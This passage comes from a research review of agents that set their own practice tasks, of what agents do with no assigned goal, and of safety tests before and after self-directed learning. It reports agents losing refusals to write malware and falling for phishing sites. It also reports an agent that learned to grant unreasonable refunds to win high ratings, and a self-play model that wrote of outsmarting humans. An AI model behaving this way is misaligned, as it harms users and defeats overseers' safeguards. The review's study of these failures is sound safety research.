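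Choi and colleagues used three tests. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for email, shopping and payments. BFCL v3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. MCP-Universe uses real tool servers for work such as financial analysis and managing code repositories. The table compares ways of producing the advice, with scores averaged over three runs.

| Source of the advice | AppWorld | BFCL v3 | MCP-Universe |
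|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 53.1% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Documentation only | 54.7% | 34.3% | 32.8% |
| Free exploration of the tools | 54.7% | 46.1% | 33.1% |
| Exploration steered towards unused tools | 55.6% | 43.9% | 34.6% |
| Self-proposed practice tasks | 70.2% | 53.1% | 37.5% |
| AppWorld's human-written training tasks | 67.8% | – | – |
| Test tasks, as they arrive | 71.3% | 51.6% | 41.2% |

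In AppWorld, using the tools to complete a task helped, while reading about them or trying them out hardly did. Practice on self-proposed tasks also worked slightly better than practice on AppWorld's own training tasks, which came with feedback based on the correct results. Most of the difference came from a harder test in which every task needs at least one app that the training tasks leave out. Three other models were tested only on AppWorld's ordinary tasks, and self-proposed practice worked slightly better for two of them and slightly worse for the third. This is good evidence that, at least in simulated apps, a model can build written advice from its own tasks instead of human ones.

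A few human examples still helped. Starting from ten solved training tasks raised the score on AppWorld's ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 85.1%. The gains were also much smaller on MCP-Universe's real servers, where the average rose by 5.4 points and success at managing repositories only from 8.1% to 10.1%.

### Bad practice and the value of a record

Choi and colleagues then removed parts of the loop. The scores below cover AppWorld's ordinary tasks and the basic category of BFCL v3.

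| Version | AppWorld | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 69.6% | 43.7% |
| Practice with no verifier | 47.8% | 59.5% |
| Verifier only | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| Verifier and practice history | 81.5% | 60.8% |
| Verifier and environment facts | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| All three | 83.7% | 65.2% |

Unfiltered practice lowered the agent's score in AppWorld by 22 points because the agent stored lessons from impossible tasks and failed attempts, then followed them later. Skipping the filter did much less harm in BFCL v3, where the verifier rejected 9% of proposed tasks as impossible, compared with 26% in AppWorld. Voyager also did much worse without self-verification, but the AppWorld agent ended up worse than if it had never practised.

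Keeping a history of past practice added about 3 points in AppWorld, whether or not the proposer also had facts about the environment. In BFCL v3, the history lowered the score by 1.2 points without those facts and raised it by 1.2 with them. These effects are similar in size to the gains from adaptation on websites and in slide software.

The history works partly as a novelty criterion, because it shows the proposer which tools it has neglected and which tasks it would be repeating. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that novelty adds a little beyond validity. It can't separate novelty from difficulty, since the prompt also includes an instruction to propose harder tasks once the agent has solved the earlier ones. Pursuing neglected tools also produced more impossible tasks. In AppWorld, the history raised their share from 26% to 33%, or from 5% to 16% when the proposer also had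 the facts.

### Practice drawn from a law firm's files

A company's most important knowledge is often in its documents, which don't respond to the agent's actions. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of practice on a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. The benchmark models a fictional law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 files. The agent must answer questions such as which of the firm's intellectual property cases ended in a settlement, and an answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion on a marking scheme.

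The model first built a guide to the files. It then wrote practice questions from the documents, answered them, and saved 13 skills for tasks such as tracing versions of a contract and checking figures against conflicting sources. This preparation cut the number of steps and the amount of text the agent read by a fifth to a quarter. It hardly changed the success rate on 100 test questions, which rose from 30% to 33% with one model and fell from 35% to 34% with another.

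The large gains came next, when several copies of the model worked through 150 of the benchmark's training questions and revised the skills using feedback on their answers.

| Skills available | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 35% |
| After studying the files and self-set practice | 33% | 34% |
| After the benchmark's training questions | 55% | 46% |

The 55% for DeepSeek is inflated because Zhu and colleagues ran five rounds and reported the one with the highest test score. Test scores across the rounds ranged from 43% to 55% and averaged 49%. The round that scored best on the training questions reached 48% on the test, which is still 15 points higher than self-set practice achieved.

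The settlement question suggests why the feedback mattered. Before learning, the agent searched for words like "patent" and "trade secret" and included an employment dispute that involved a trade secret. After learning, it used the firm's records of which department handled each case and left that dispute out. Both readings make sense to an outsider, so a model that writes its own question and marks its own answer could easily practise the wrong one without detecting the error.

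The two stages also differed in how much work the system did, so these results don't prove that self-set questions are inferior. A fair test would run the same five rounds, with the same number of learners, on 150 questions written by the model. The strong starting point may also have left little for study to improve. Zhu and colleagues cite an evaluation by the company Engram in which studying the same firm's files raised a weaker agent's score from 21.6% to 31.0%.

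### Whether self-written skills help in office work

Some broader evidence looks discouraging. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no skills, skills prepared in advance, and skills written by the model. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, the benchmark's first version covered 86 tasks in 11 fields, including office work and finance. The self-written skills lowered the success rate by an average of 1.3 points compared with no skills.

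That average is weak evidence about Voyager's method unless the agents practised before writing their advice. Writing advice from general knowledge is closer to Preping's documentation-only version, which gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points. With the same model, practice that passed the verifier gained between 5 and 19 points. An average over 11 fields could also hide a benefit or a loss in office work. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's tasks have since been replaced and others altered, so a simple comparison with newer results won't settle the question.

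Skills written after practice can also make an agent perform worse. In Recursa's simpler version, one learner handled all 150 training questions. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the test success rate fell from 35% before any learning to 28% in the fourth round, and ended at 37%. The average share of marking criteria the agent met was lower in every round than with no skills. According to *SoK*, this can happen when a skill gives conflicting guidance on a task the model already does well, as in the task with the worst loss in *SkillsBench*, 39.3 points.

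The strongest evidence for self-written skills in an office program is still FRIDAY's large gain on a very small spreadsheet test. Together, these experiments suggest that an agent's own skills help when the software makes mistakes visible, as a spreadsheet or an app does when a command fails. In the legal work, the hard part was judging what belonged in the answer, and there self-set practice saved effort while the benchmark's questions improved the results.

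### What a company would have to supply

Minecraft's rules are complete, and the game enforces them. A company's rules may be in a manual, an old email or an experienced employee's head, and its software may accept actions that they forbid. When Choi and colleagues tested Preping with poorer documentation, removing descriptions and constraints lowered the score by 2.7 points in AppWorld and 5.9 in BFCL v3, and adding irrelevant documents lowered it by 4.9 and 7.2. The agent still did better than with no practice, probably because it could discover how the tools behaved by using them. But using the tools would not reveal that a payment needed approval if the software processed it without one. Choi and colleagues did not test incorrect documents, although outdated policies may be more common in companies than missing ones.

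People also have to agree on what counts as success, and even professional test writers get this wrong. Zhu and colleagues found 46 faulty criteria affecting 30 of the law firm benchmark's 250 tasks. Under one criterion, an internal memo counted as proof of a loan's terms, but the signed agreement containing the same terms did not. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could pass 40% of the airline benchmark's tasks by doing nothing, and they removed those tasks. A shop may well want the agent to do nothing when a customer asks for a forbidden refund, so a company has to decide which refusals are correct rather than delete every such task.

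The agent also needs somewhere safe to practise. Zhou and colleagues reset the shop's database each time the model wrote a task, and Zhu and colleagues kept their agent in isolated environments with almost no network access. A company would need a copy of its order system that also imitates the payment provider, the warehouse and the customers, or the agent's practice refunds could reach real accounts. Filling the copy with real records could expose private data, because the agent saves what it sees. In AppWorld, the notes for Preping's proposer recorded which app held the user's passwords and which command would retrieve them.

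None of these experiments took place inside a working company's systems. MCP-Universe comes closest because its servers are real, but its tasks come from a benchmark. To test whether self-chosen practice helps in a company, researchers could have two agents practice in the same copy of its software for the same number of attempts. One would practice on tasks from staff and the other on tasks it set itself. Staff who didn't know which agent was which would then judge their work on later requests, including those the agents should refuse.

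## What agents choose to do when nobody assigns a task

Voyager's designers fixed the overall aim and left only the practice tasks to GPT-4. Several researchers have since removed the aim as well and watched what agents do. Their studies show which tasks models tend to pick, and how much the choice depends on the prompt and on what the agent has to work with. They can't show that freely chosen tasks make good practice, because none of them measured whether the agents became better at later work.

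### A small model with a folder of files

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, set its own tasks. At the start of each run, the agent uses its notes from earlier runs to write itself a task. It then solves the task by writing and running code, and it can list, read and write files in the folder that contains its own program. Finally, it decides what to save in its notes.

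Over several unsupervised runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. It did very well on the tasks it set itself. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data, and that the model was probably never trained to invent tasks.

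The agent often repeated tasks because its notes were incomplete. If it didn't record a finished task, or saved the result without the task, it set the same task again. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. Voyager's program kept this record automatically. A few lines of code could therefore fix some of the small model's repetition.

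The agent's lack of exploration is harder to explain away. It looked through the folder only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When a user asked for something more novel, the next task changed accordingly, but the agent didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

The study is purely qualitative and doesn't count how often the behaviors it describes occurred. It shows that a model can be good at solving tasks and still be poor at choosing them. It doesn't compare the model with a larger one, so it can't show that stronger models have the same weakness.

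### Stronger models on an empty computer

Much stronger models can be just as predictable. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026), an essay by a researcher in human-AI interaction, describes giving coding agents a clean computer and telling them to decide what to do. Each ran for 42 rounds and could build on its earlier work. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app, a standard beginner's project. Starting again on a fresh machine sometimes changed the programming language but never the theme. Both agents ended up with code too disorganised to maintain.

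Ou then gave Claude one guideline, to spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Claude moved on to more advanced mathematical versions of the same idea, whereas without the guideline it kept adding shallow features to its simulation. The comparison was informal and Ou judged the results himself, so it is weak evidence that even a rough instruction about how to divide effort can change what an agent does.

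In an earlier trial, one model proposed features for a software project while others built, tested and documented them. Over a week, the proposals shrank to changes such as renaming a variable or adjusting a log format. This resembles the way tasks narrow in self-play, although the trial involved no training.

Ou acknowledges that he used only one version of each model and one kind of environment. He also points out that a computer with a terminal already suggests programming.

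### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to work with. They could save and search notes and message a human operator, who answered briefly but did not start conversations. They could not run code. The prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the input for the next.

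Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 designed a search algorithm based on ants that mark bad routes as well as good ones, wrote the code, and found four bugs by working through it without running it. In one self-experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead. One Opus run began with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness.

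Three runs per model are too few to support Szeider's description of some models' behaviour as deterministic. A model that built projects 60% of the time would do so in all three runs about one time in five. The difference between companies is more convincing, because OpenAI's models built projects in all six runs and the other models did so in only one of twelve. Szeider also set the models to produce output with little randomness, which would make repeated runs more alike. Grok had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

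In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent mainly studied itself. The set-up probably encouraged this, because the prompt described the agent as existing in cycles with persistent memories, and there was little else to investigate. The operator may also have influenced this behavior. Sonnet and Opus sent the operator about eight messages per run, compared with about two for GPT-5 and fewer than one for o3. In a Gemini run, the operator explained that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

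No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to continue past the end of its session. The agents could have asked the operator for more tools, so the lack of requests is informative. The lack of escape attempts is much less informative, because the agents had only notes and messages and no practical way to escape. Even for behaviour that was possible, seeing none in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

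### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, a public experiment, gives agents far more to explore. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says that each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the others. The organisers usually assign a goal for a week or more, but sometimes let the agents choose. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account, describes 27 agents running for eight hours a day and says that the Village is not a controlled study. AI Digest warns that the weekly summaries, which a language model writes, may contain mistakes.

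AI Digest reports that the agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story together during a free period in May 2025. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that one agent played the number puzzle 2048 that August and another finished a newsletter. But the agents spent most of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes.

In October, an organiser asked the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, and AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a much more varied week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, o3 worked on a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled a news digest. Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote a document on AI ethics and governance.

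In December, the organiser dropped the October restrictions that had ruled out familiar work. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that two Gemini models went back to cataloguing supposed bugs until he told them that most were their own errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on emptying their inboxes, which the organiser had suggested as a side task. The restrictions may have led to more variety in October, but some of the models were also different.

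Newer models took part in February 2026, and much of what they made was about the Village itself. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the agents built an archive of the Village's history, a handbook for running it, and a timeline of 487 events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly about how agents work together. Some projects were about other things, such as GPT-5's tool for checking calendar files. Claude Opus 4.6 made a toolkit for community clean-ups, but the agents' previous assignment had been to get a park cleaned.

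The organiser's opening message may have influenced these choices. In it, the organiser announced that the longest-serving agent was about to retire and urged the others to keep acting rather than wait. Both could encourage an agent to write about the group's past, which it can do quickly and without outside help. The agents also discussed their plans in the shared chat, so the dozen similar projects can't be counted as independent choices.

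AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose a goal for everyone, and that the group made an interactive fiction game and then started a knowledge base. Some preferences also show up in assigned work. In its review of 2025, AI Digest says that GPT-5 and o3 are notorious for neglecting their goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks.

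These agents undertook far larger projects than Nachkov and colleagues' small model did. But many of the projects they chose were still things a language model can make from text and code it already has, and few depended on finding out what somebody outside the Village needed.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agents had no assigned tasks, but each had a standing aim to stay alive, which meant not spending all of its budget for running its model. One agent wrote essays and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music. One made a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for it, so the idea for a task could still come from a person even when nobody assigned one.

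At first, the agents mostly replied to messages. The software they were built on described them as personal assistants with no independent goals and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. Masumori and colleagues removed those instructions and described each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, but the researchers say they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effect of this rewording.

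Their measure may also overstate how often the agents wrote spontaneously. It counts a message as spontaneous if nobody has written in the previous 15 minutes, but the software regularly woke the agents whether or not anyone had written. The chat became quieter later in the study, so more messages could qualify even if the agents took no more initiative than before.

No agent earned enough to survive on its starting balance of $600, so the researchers began giving each one $15 a day. The first outside income was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. The agents struggled partly because websites require phone numbers or tests designed to exclude programs. But Masumori and colleagues also conclude that a model that competently solves assigned problems is markedly weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. They suggest adding a layer that gives the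 agent concrete tasks, as GPT-4 did in Voyager.

### Who sets the goals in working systems

Agents that do real work usually have much less freedom than those in these experiments. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began after the user had been away for 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task, but it chose from built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving itself. A preset policy ruled out payments, external publishing, and destructive changes.

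AI companies also say that people set the direction of their research. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. But the company says that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

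Some usage data, all reported by OpenAI itself, support this account. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that the coding agents produced, but share of text is a poor measure of influence, because a one-sentence decision about what to study can lead to thousands of lines of code.

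In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The measure includes work done under human supervision, and leading work in this sense doesn't mean deciding what the company should research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research more efficient while people keep control of its direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. This measures how well a model carries out long tasks, which people can assign just as they assign short ones.

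The division of work in these companies is therefore similar to Voyager's, but their figures cover useful work, while Voyager's tasks were practice.

### What Voyager's aim and world may have contributed

Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 to seek variety, and Minecraft kept supplying new things to find. These two conditions, rather than GPT-4's own sense of what is interesting, may explain much of what Voyager chose to do. Szeider's agents had neither, and most of them studied themselves. This explanation is an inference from very different studies, none of which ran Voyager without its fixed aim.

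A varied world doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The Village agents had the whole internet, yet in February 2026 they spent much of their time on their own history. Adding an aim didn't solve the problem in OpenLife, where the agents produced varied work but hardly any income. An agent trying to earn a living online had no equivalent of Minecraft's well-documented sequence of tools to follow.

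A direct test would keep Voyager's model, game and task record but remove the aim and the request for novel, interesting tasks from the prompt. The game and the record would explain more of Voyager's discoveries if the agent still found about 60 kinds of item, while the designers' instructions would explain more if it kept gathering wood. The instructions would probably matter even more in an accounts program, where the screens look much the same from day to day.

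## Safety tests before and after self-directed learning

Giving agents the same safety test before and after they learn can show whether practice makes them more willing to do harm, which watching what they do with free time cannot. Researchers have run such tests on Absolute Zero, the self-play programming system, and on SEAgent, which practises in desktop software, and both did worse after learning. But agents that learned from tasks written by people also did worse. None of these studies compared a self-directed agent with a matching one trained on human-chosen tasks, so it is still unknown how much self-chosen practice contributed to the decline.

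### Models that wrote their own programming problems

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four published Absolute Zero models and the models they were trained from. They gave every model the same harmful requests from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). The table gives the share of answers that a judge model marked as safe.

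| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 for code, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 for code, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% |

All 12 rates fell, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent drops, given that one of the tests is so large, although a 4.5-point drop on HarmBench is only 18 answers. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the two smaller models. They repeated HarmBench every ten steps, and the safe rate gradually fell.

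These models had little safety training for self-play to erode, because base models learn to continue text and get little or no training in refusing requests. Roughly a third of the four models' answers on HarmBench were unsafe before self-play began. A weak model can also look safe because it answers badly. HEx-PHI counts an answer as unsafe only if it gets the worst of five marks, so a half-useful reply to a harmful request counts as safe. Self-play made the models more capable (the smaller code model's score on one maths test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%), so some of the new unsafe answers may come from greater competence rather than lost caution.

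That can't be the whole explanation. On RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software, Shao and colleagues counted only clear refusals, and the two code models almost stopped refusing. They also tested AgentGen, in which a language model generates environments and planning tasks for an agent to train on. Its safe rate fell too, although it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

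### A desktop agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations on a computer. The agent completed something unsafe in 39.5% of cases before practice and 55.3% afterwards. On phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The rate fell in one of the ten categories, from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep programs out. Each category has only about 14 cases, so a different result in three of them can change the rate by 20 points. The overall rise is therefore better evidence than the change in any single category.

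In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture and a threatening caption into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused. The trained agent opened an image editor, typed the caption and saved the file. In another case, the user asked for help with a question on the website of an AI assistant, but the browser warned that the page was not secure. The original agent clicked on the text box, waited and reported failure. It may have been acting cautiously, or it may have just given up.

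SEAgent's practice had tripled its success on ordinary desktop tasks, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded. By that measure too, the agent got worse in most categories. They conclude that it had "completely lost" its awareness of phishing sites. This overstates their figures, since the agent still avoided an unsafe outcome in more than a quarter of the phishing cases.

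### Memories of harmless work

Voyager never retrained its model, so tests of stored experience come closer to its design. Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent different from the similarly named SEAgent, running on the very large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified over three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then added these strategies to its prompt and gave it the RedCode-Gen requests for malicious software.

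Without the memories, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of its answers counted as successful attacks. With them, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% counted as successful attacks. The remaining 25% were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The drop in refusals is much larger than Absolute Zero's drop on the general safety tests.

Some of the drop in refusals may come from the wording of the prompt that presented the memories. The original prompt was one line calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The new prompt added repeated instructions to use what the model had learned to complete the current task, which could weaken refusals whatever the memories contained. A run with the same wording and an empty memory would separate the effect of the wording from that of the memories.

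Feedback can also teach an agent the wrong lesson. In a simulation of customer service, an agent answered requests for 100 rounds while another model scored its replies. The agent's behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60 and then deteriorated sharply. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

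Shao and colleagues then wrote such misleading experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one run, the judge found that the memories had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to an inappropriate decision in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. None of the models tested made such decisions without the memories. One model reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned better ratings in the past. These results show that a flawed score can do harm through an agent's memory, but they don't show who should choose the practice tasks, because the agents hadn't practised.

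### Why harmless experience weakens refusals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested stored experience on a larger scale. They left seven language models unchanged and gave them notes from harmless tasks in existing benchmarks, either 812 tasks on websites or 269 in a simulated home. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that an agent carries out, on BrowserART (100 harmful browser tasks), the web part of Agent-SafetyBench (657 cases) and SafeAgentBench (269 dangerous household instructions). The table gives the rates before and after for five of the models.

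| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, by 1.8 to 14 points. These increases are much smaller than SE-Agent's 45-point drop in refusals, though the two studies used different models, prompts and requests. Zhao and colleagues also report relative changes, which look larger. For example, GPT-4o's 35.1% increase on BrowserART means 13 more harmful tasks out of 100.

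In another version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. The attack success rate rose within the first few dozen tasks and never returned to its starting level. In one run of more than 800 steps, it rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that notes from finished tasks describe how to act but contain almost nothing about when to stop. In one example, a household agent had notes about following a sequence of steps and using its knowledge of the room. Although none of this advice was harmful by itself, the agent used it to plan how to open a cabinet and break a window, which it had not done without the notes.

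Three annotators sorted the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the notes gave either general advice about carrying out tasks or advice that is dangerous only in some situations, such as how to light something. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the right format. Those agents had looked safe earlier because they couldn't write a valid plan. As with Absolute Zero and SEAgent, part of the measured drop in safety comes from the agent becoming more capable.

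Long prompts can impair a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with wordier instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks originally, 51% with the notes and 38% with the wordier instructions. Giving an agent more notes at once also made it less safe. These results are good evidence that the content of the notes matters. However, the wordier instructions restated the agent's original ones, so notes about an unrelated subject would have been a stricter control.

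### What self-chosen tasks contributed

Shao and colleagues gave the RedCode-Gen requests to five systems, three of which had learned from problems that people supplied. The last two columns show how often each system refused to write malicious software.

| System | What learning changed | Who supplied the tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | Weights | The model itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
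| Absolute Zero, 14 billion | Weights | The model itself | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory | People | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| AgentNet with Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | People | 46.3% | 11.9% |
| AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Workflow | People | 36.3% | 5.6% |

AgentNet stores past attempts and retrieves the relevant ones. AFlow searches for the arrangement of model calls that solves the most programming problems. The best arrangement it found generated three answers and selected one, and it tended to select the most detailed. For a malware request, the most detailed answer could be the most harmful.

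Refusals fell sharply in every row, including SE-Agent's, where the problems came from SWE-bench rather than from the agent itself. Refusals can therefore decline even when an agent doesn't choose its own tasks. The sizes of the declines aren't comparable, since the models and methods differ. The way the requests are presented also affects the refusal rate. The last two systems used the same model, yet before any learning it refused 46.3% of the requests in one set-up and 36.3% in the other.

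Absolute Zero's problems were not harmful either. Shao and colleagues reviewed the problems and solutions from a self-play run and found ordinary programming exercises. They then trained the original 7-billion-parameter code model to imitate the correct solutions from that run. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas self-play with reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5%. The model had written the tasks in both cases, so changing only the training method increased the drop in safe rate from 7 points to about 18.

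This fits earlier work in which models did not choose their own tasks. Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and others that found ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A common explanation is that safety training makes only superficial changes to a model, so later training for another purpose easily overwrites those changes.

Reinforcement learning may weaken safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models trained this way on maths and coding tasks with automatically checked answers kept their safety on five adversarial benchmarks. If reinforcement learning does preserve safety, Absolute Zero's decline needs another explanation, and its self-chosen tasks are one possible explanation. But the paper's theoretical guarantee applies only to training that limits how far a model may move from its starting point, and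 the starting models may matter as much, so comparing separate studies can't establish what caused the decline.

A fair test would start with two copies of a model that already refuses harmful requests. One copy would practise on tasks it chose and the other on tasks that people chose. Both would have the same number of tasks, task difficulty, verifier and training method, and both would then take the same safety tests. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison.

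Other researchers have already done most of the expensive work by producing the models and written advice these tests would use. Researchers could send RedCode-Gen's requests to Wei and colleagues' self-play model and to its counterpart trained on human-written issues. This would come close to the missing test, although the two models' training tasks differed in difficulty. For agents that keep written advice, researchers could put each of Choi and colleagues' two sets of AppWorld advice, one from self-proposed tasks and one from human-written tasks, into the prompt before a series of harmful requests.

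Self-chosen practice could do worse than practice on a fixed set of tasks. A task proposer rewarded for solvable tasks has no incentive to write tasks that the agent should refuse. SWE-bench contains no such tasks either, but people can inspect a fixed set and add some before training starts. Shao and colleagues stress that there is less opportunity for this when an agent produces its own data as it learns. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* adds that self-play without safeguards could amplify a model's existing biases, and lists this among the field's unsolved problems. These arguments about supervision are plausible, but no one has yet measured how much they matter. A designer could also address the lack of refusal tasks by having the proposer write them.

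### One alarming line of reasoning

Absolute Zero reports a worrying passage from a version of its system based on Llama-3.1-8B. While inventing a deliberately difficult programming problem, the model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment".

The passage shows that self-play training can produce such text, which is reason enough to monitor what a proposer writes. It doesn't show that the model had acquired the goal of defeating people. The model was told to write problems that a solver would find hard, so talk of outsmarting someone could be an exaggerated restatement of its instructions. One example is also not enough to tell how often such passages occurred, whether training made them more common, or whether they changed anything the model did. To find out, researchers would have to count similar passages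 at several stages of training and compare them with those of a model that practised on supplied problems. Shao and colleagues' measurements don't help here because they tested Absolute Zero models based on Qwen2.5.

### Remedies and what they cost

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several kinds of learning. The table shows how much of the lost safety each one restored.

| Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
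|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training after self-play (Absolute Zero, 7 billion, base) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Reminder with stored memories (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Reminder with stored memories (SE-Agent) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Reminder with misleading memories (average over models) | Inappropriate decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
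| Warning at the step that picks an answer (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For the safety training, they used 1,000 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the safer one in each pair. This recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points the model had lost, or 13 answers out of 400. It also required extra computing time, outside data and human supervision, which a self-improving system is partly meant to avoid. They applied it once, after self-play had finished. Repeating it after every round of practice might prevent the loss from building up, but they didn't test that. They also report no new maths or programming scores for the retrained model.

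*Beyond SFT* (2025) suggests that safety training can reduce ability, though it studies reasoning models and not agents that practise by themselves. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset called STAR-1 made the models safer and largely preserved their scores on competition maths, but noticeably lowered them on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Two other safety datasets had little effect on safety or made it worse. Adding safety data doesn't guarantee an improvement in either safety or ability, so an operator would have to measure both again after each round.

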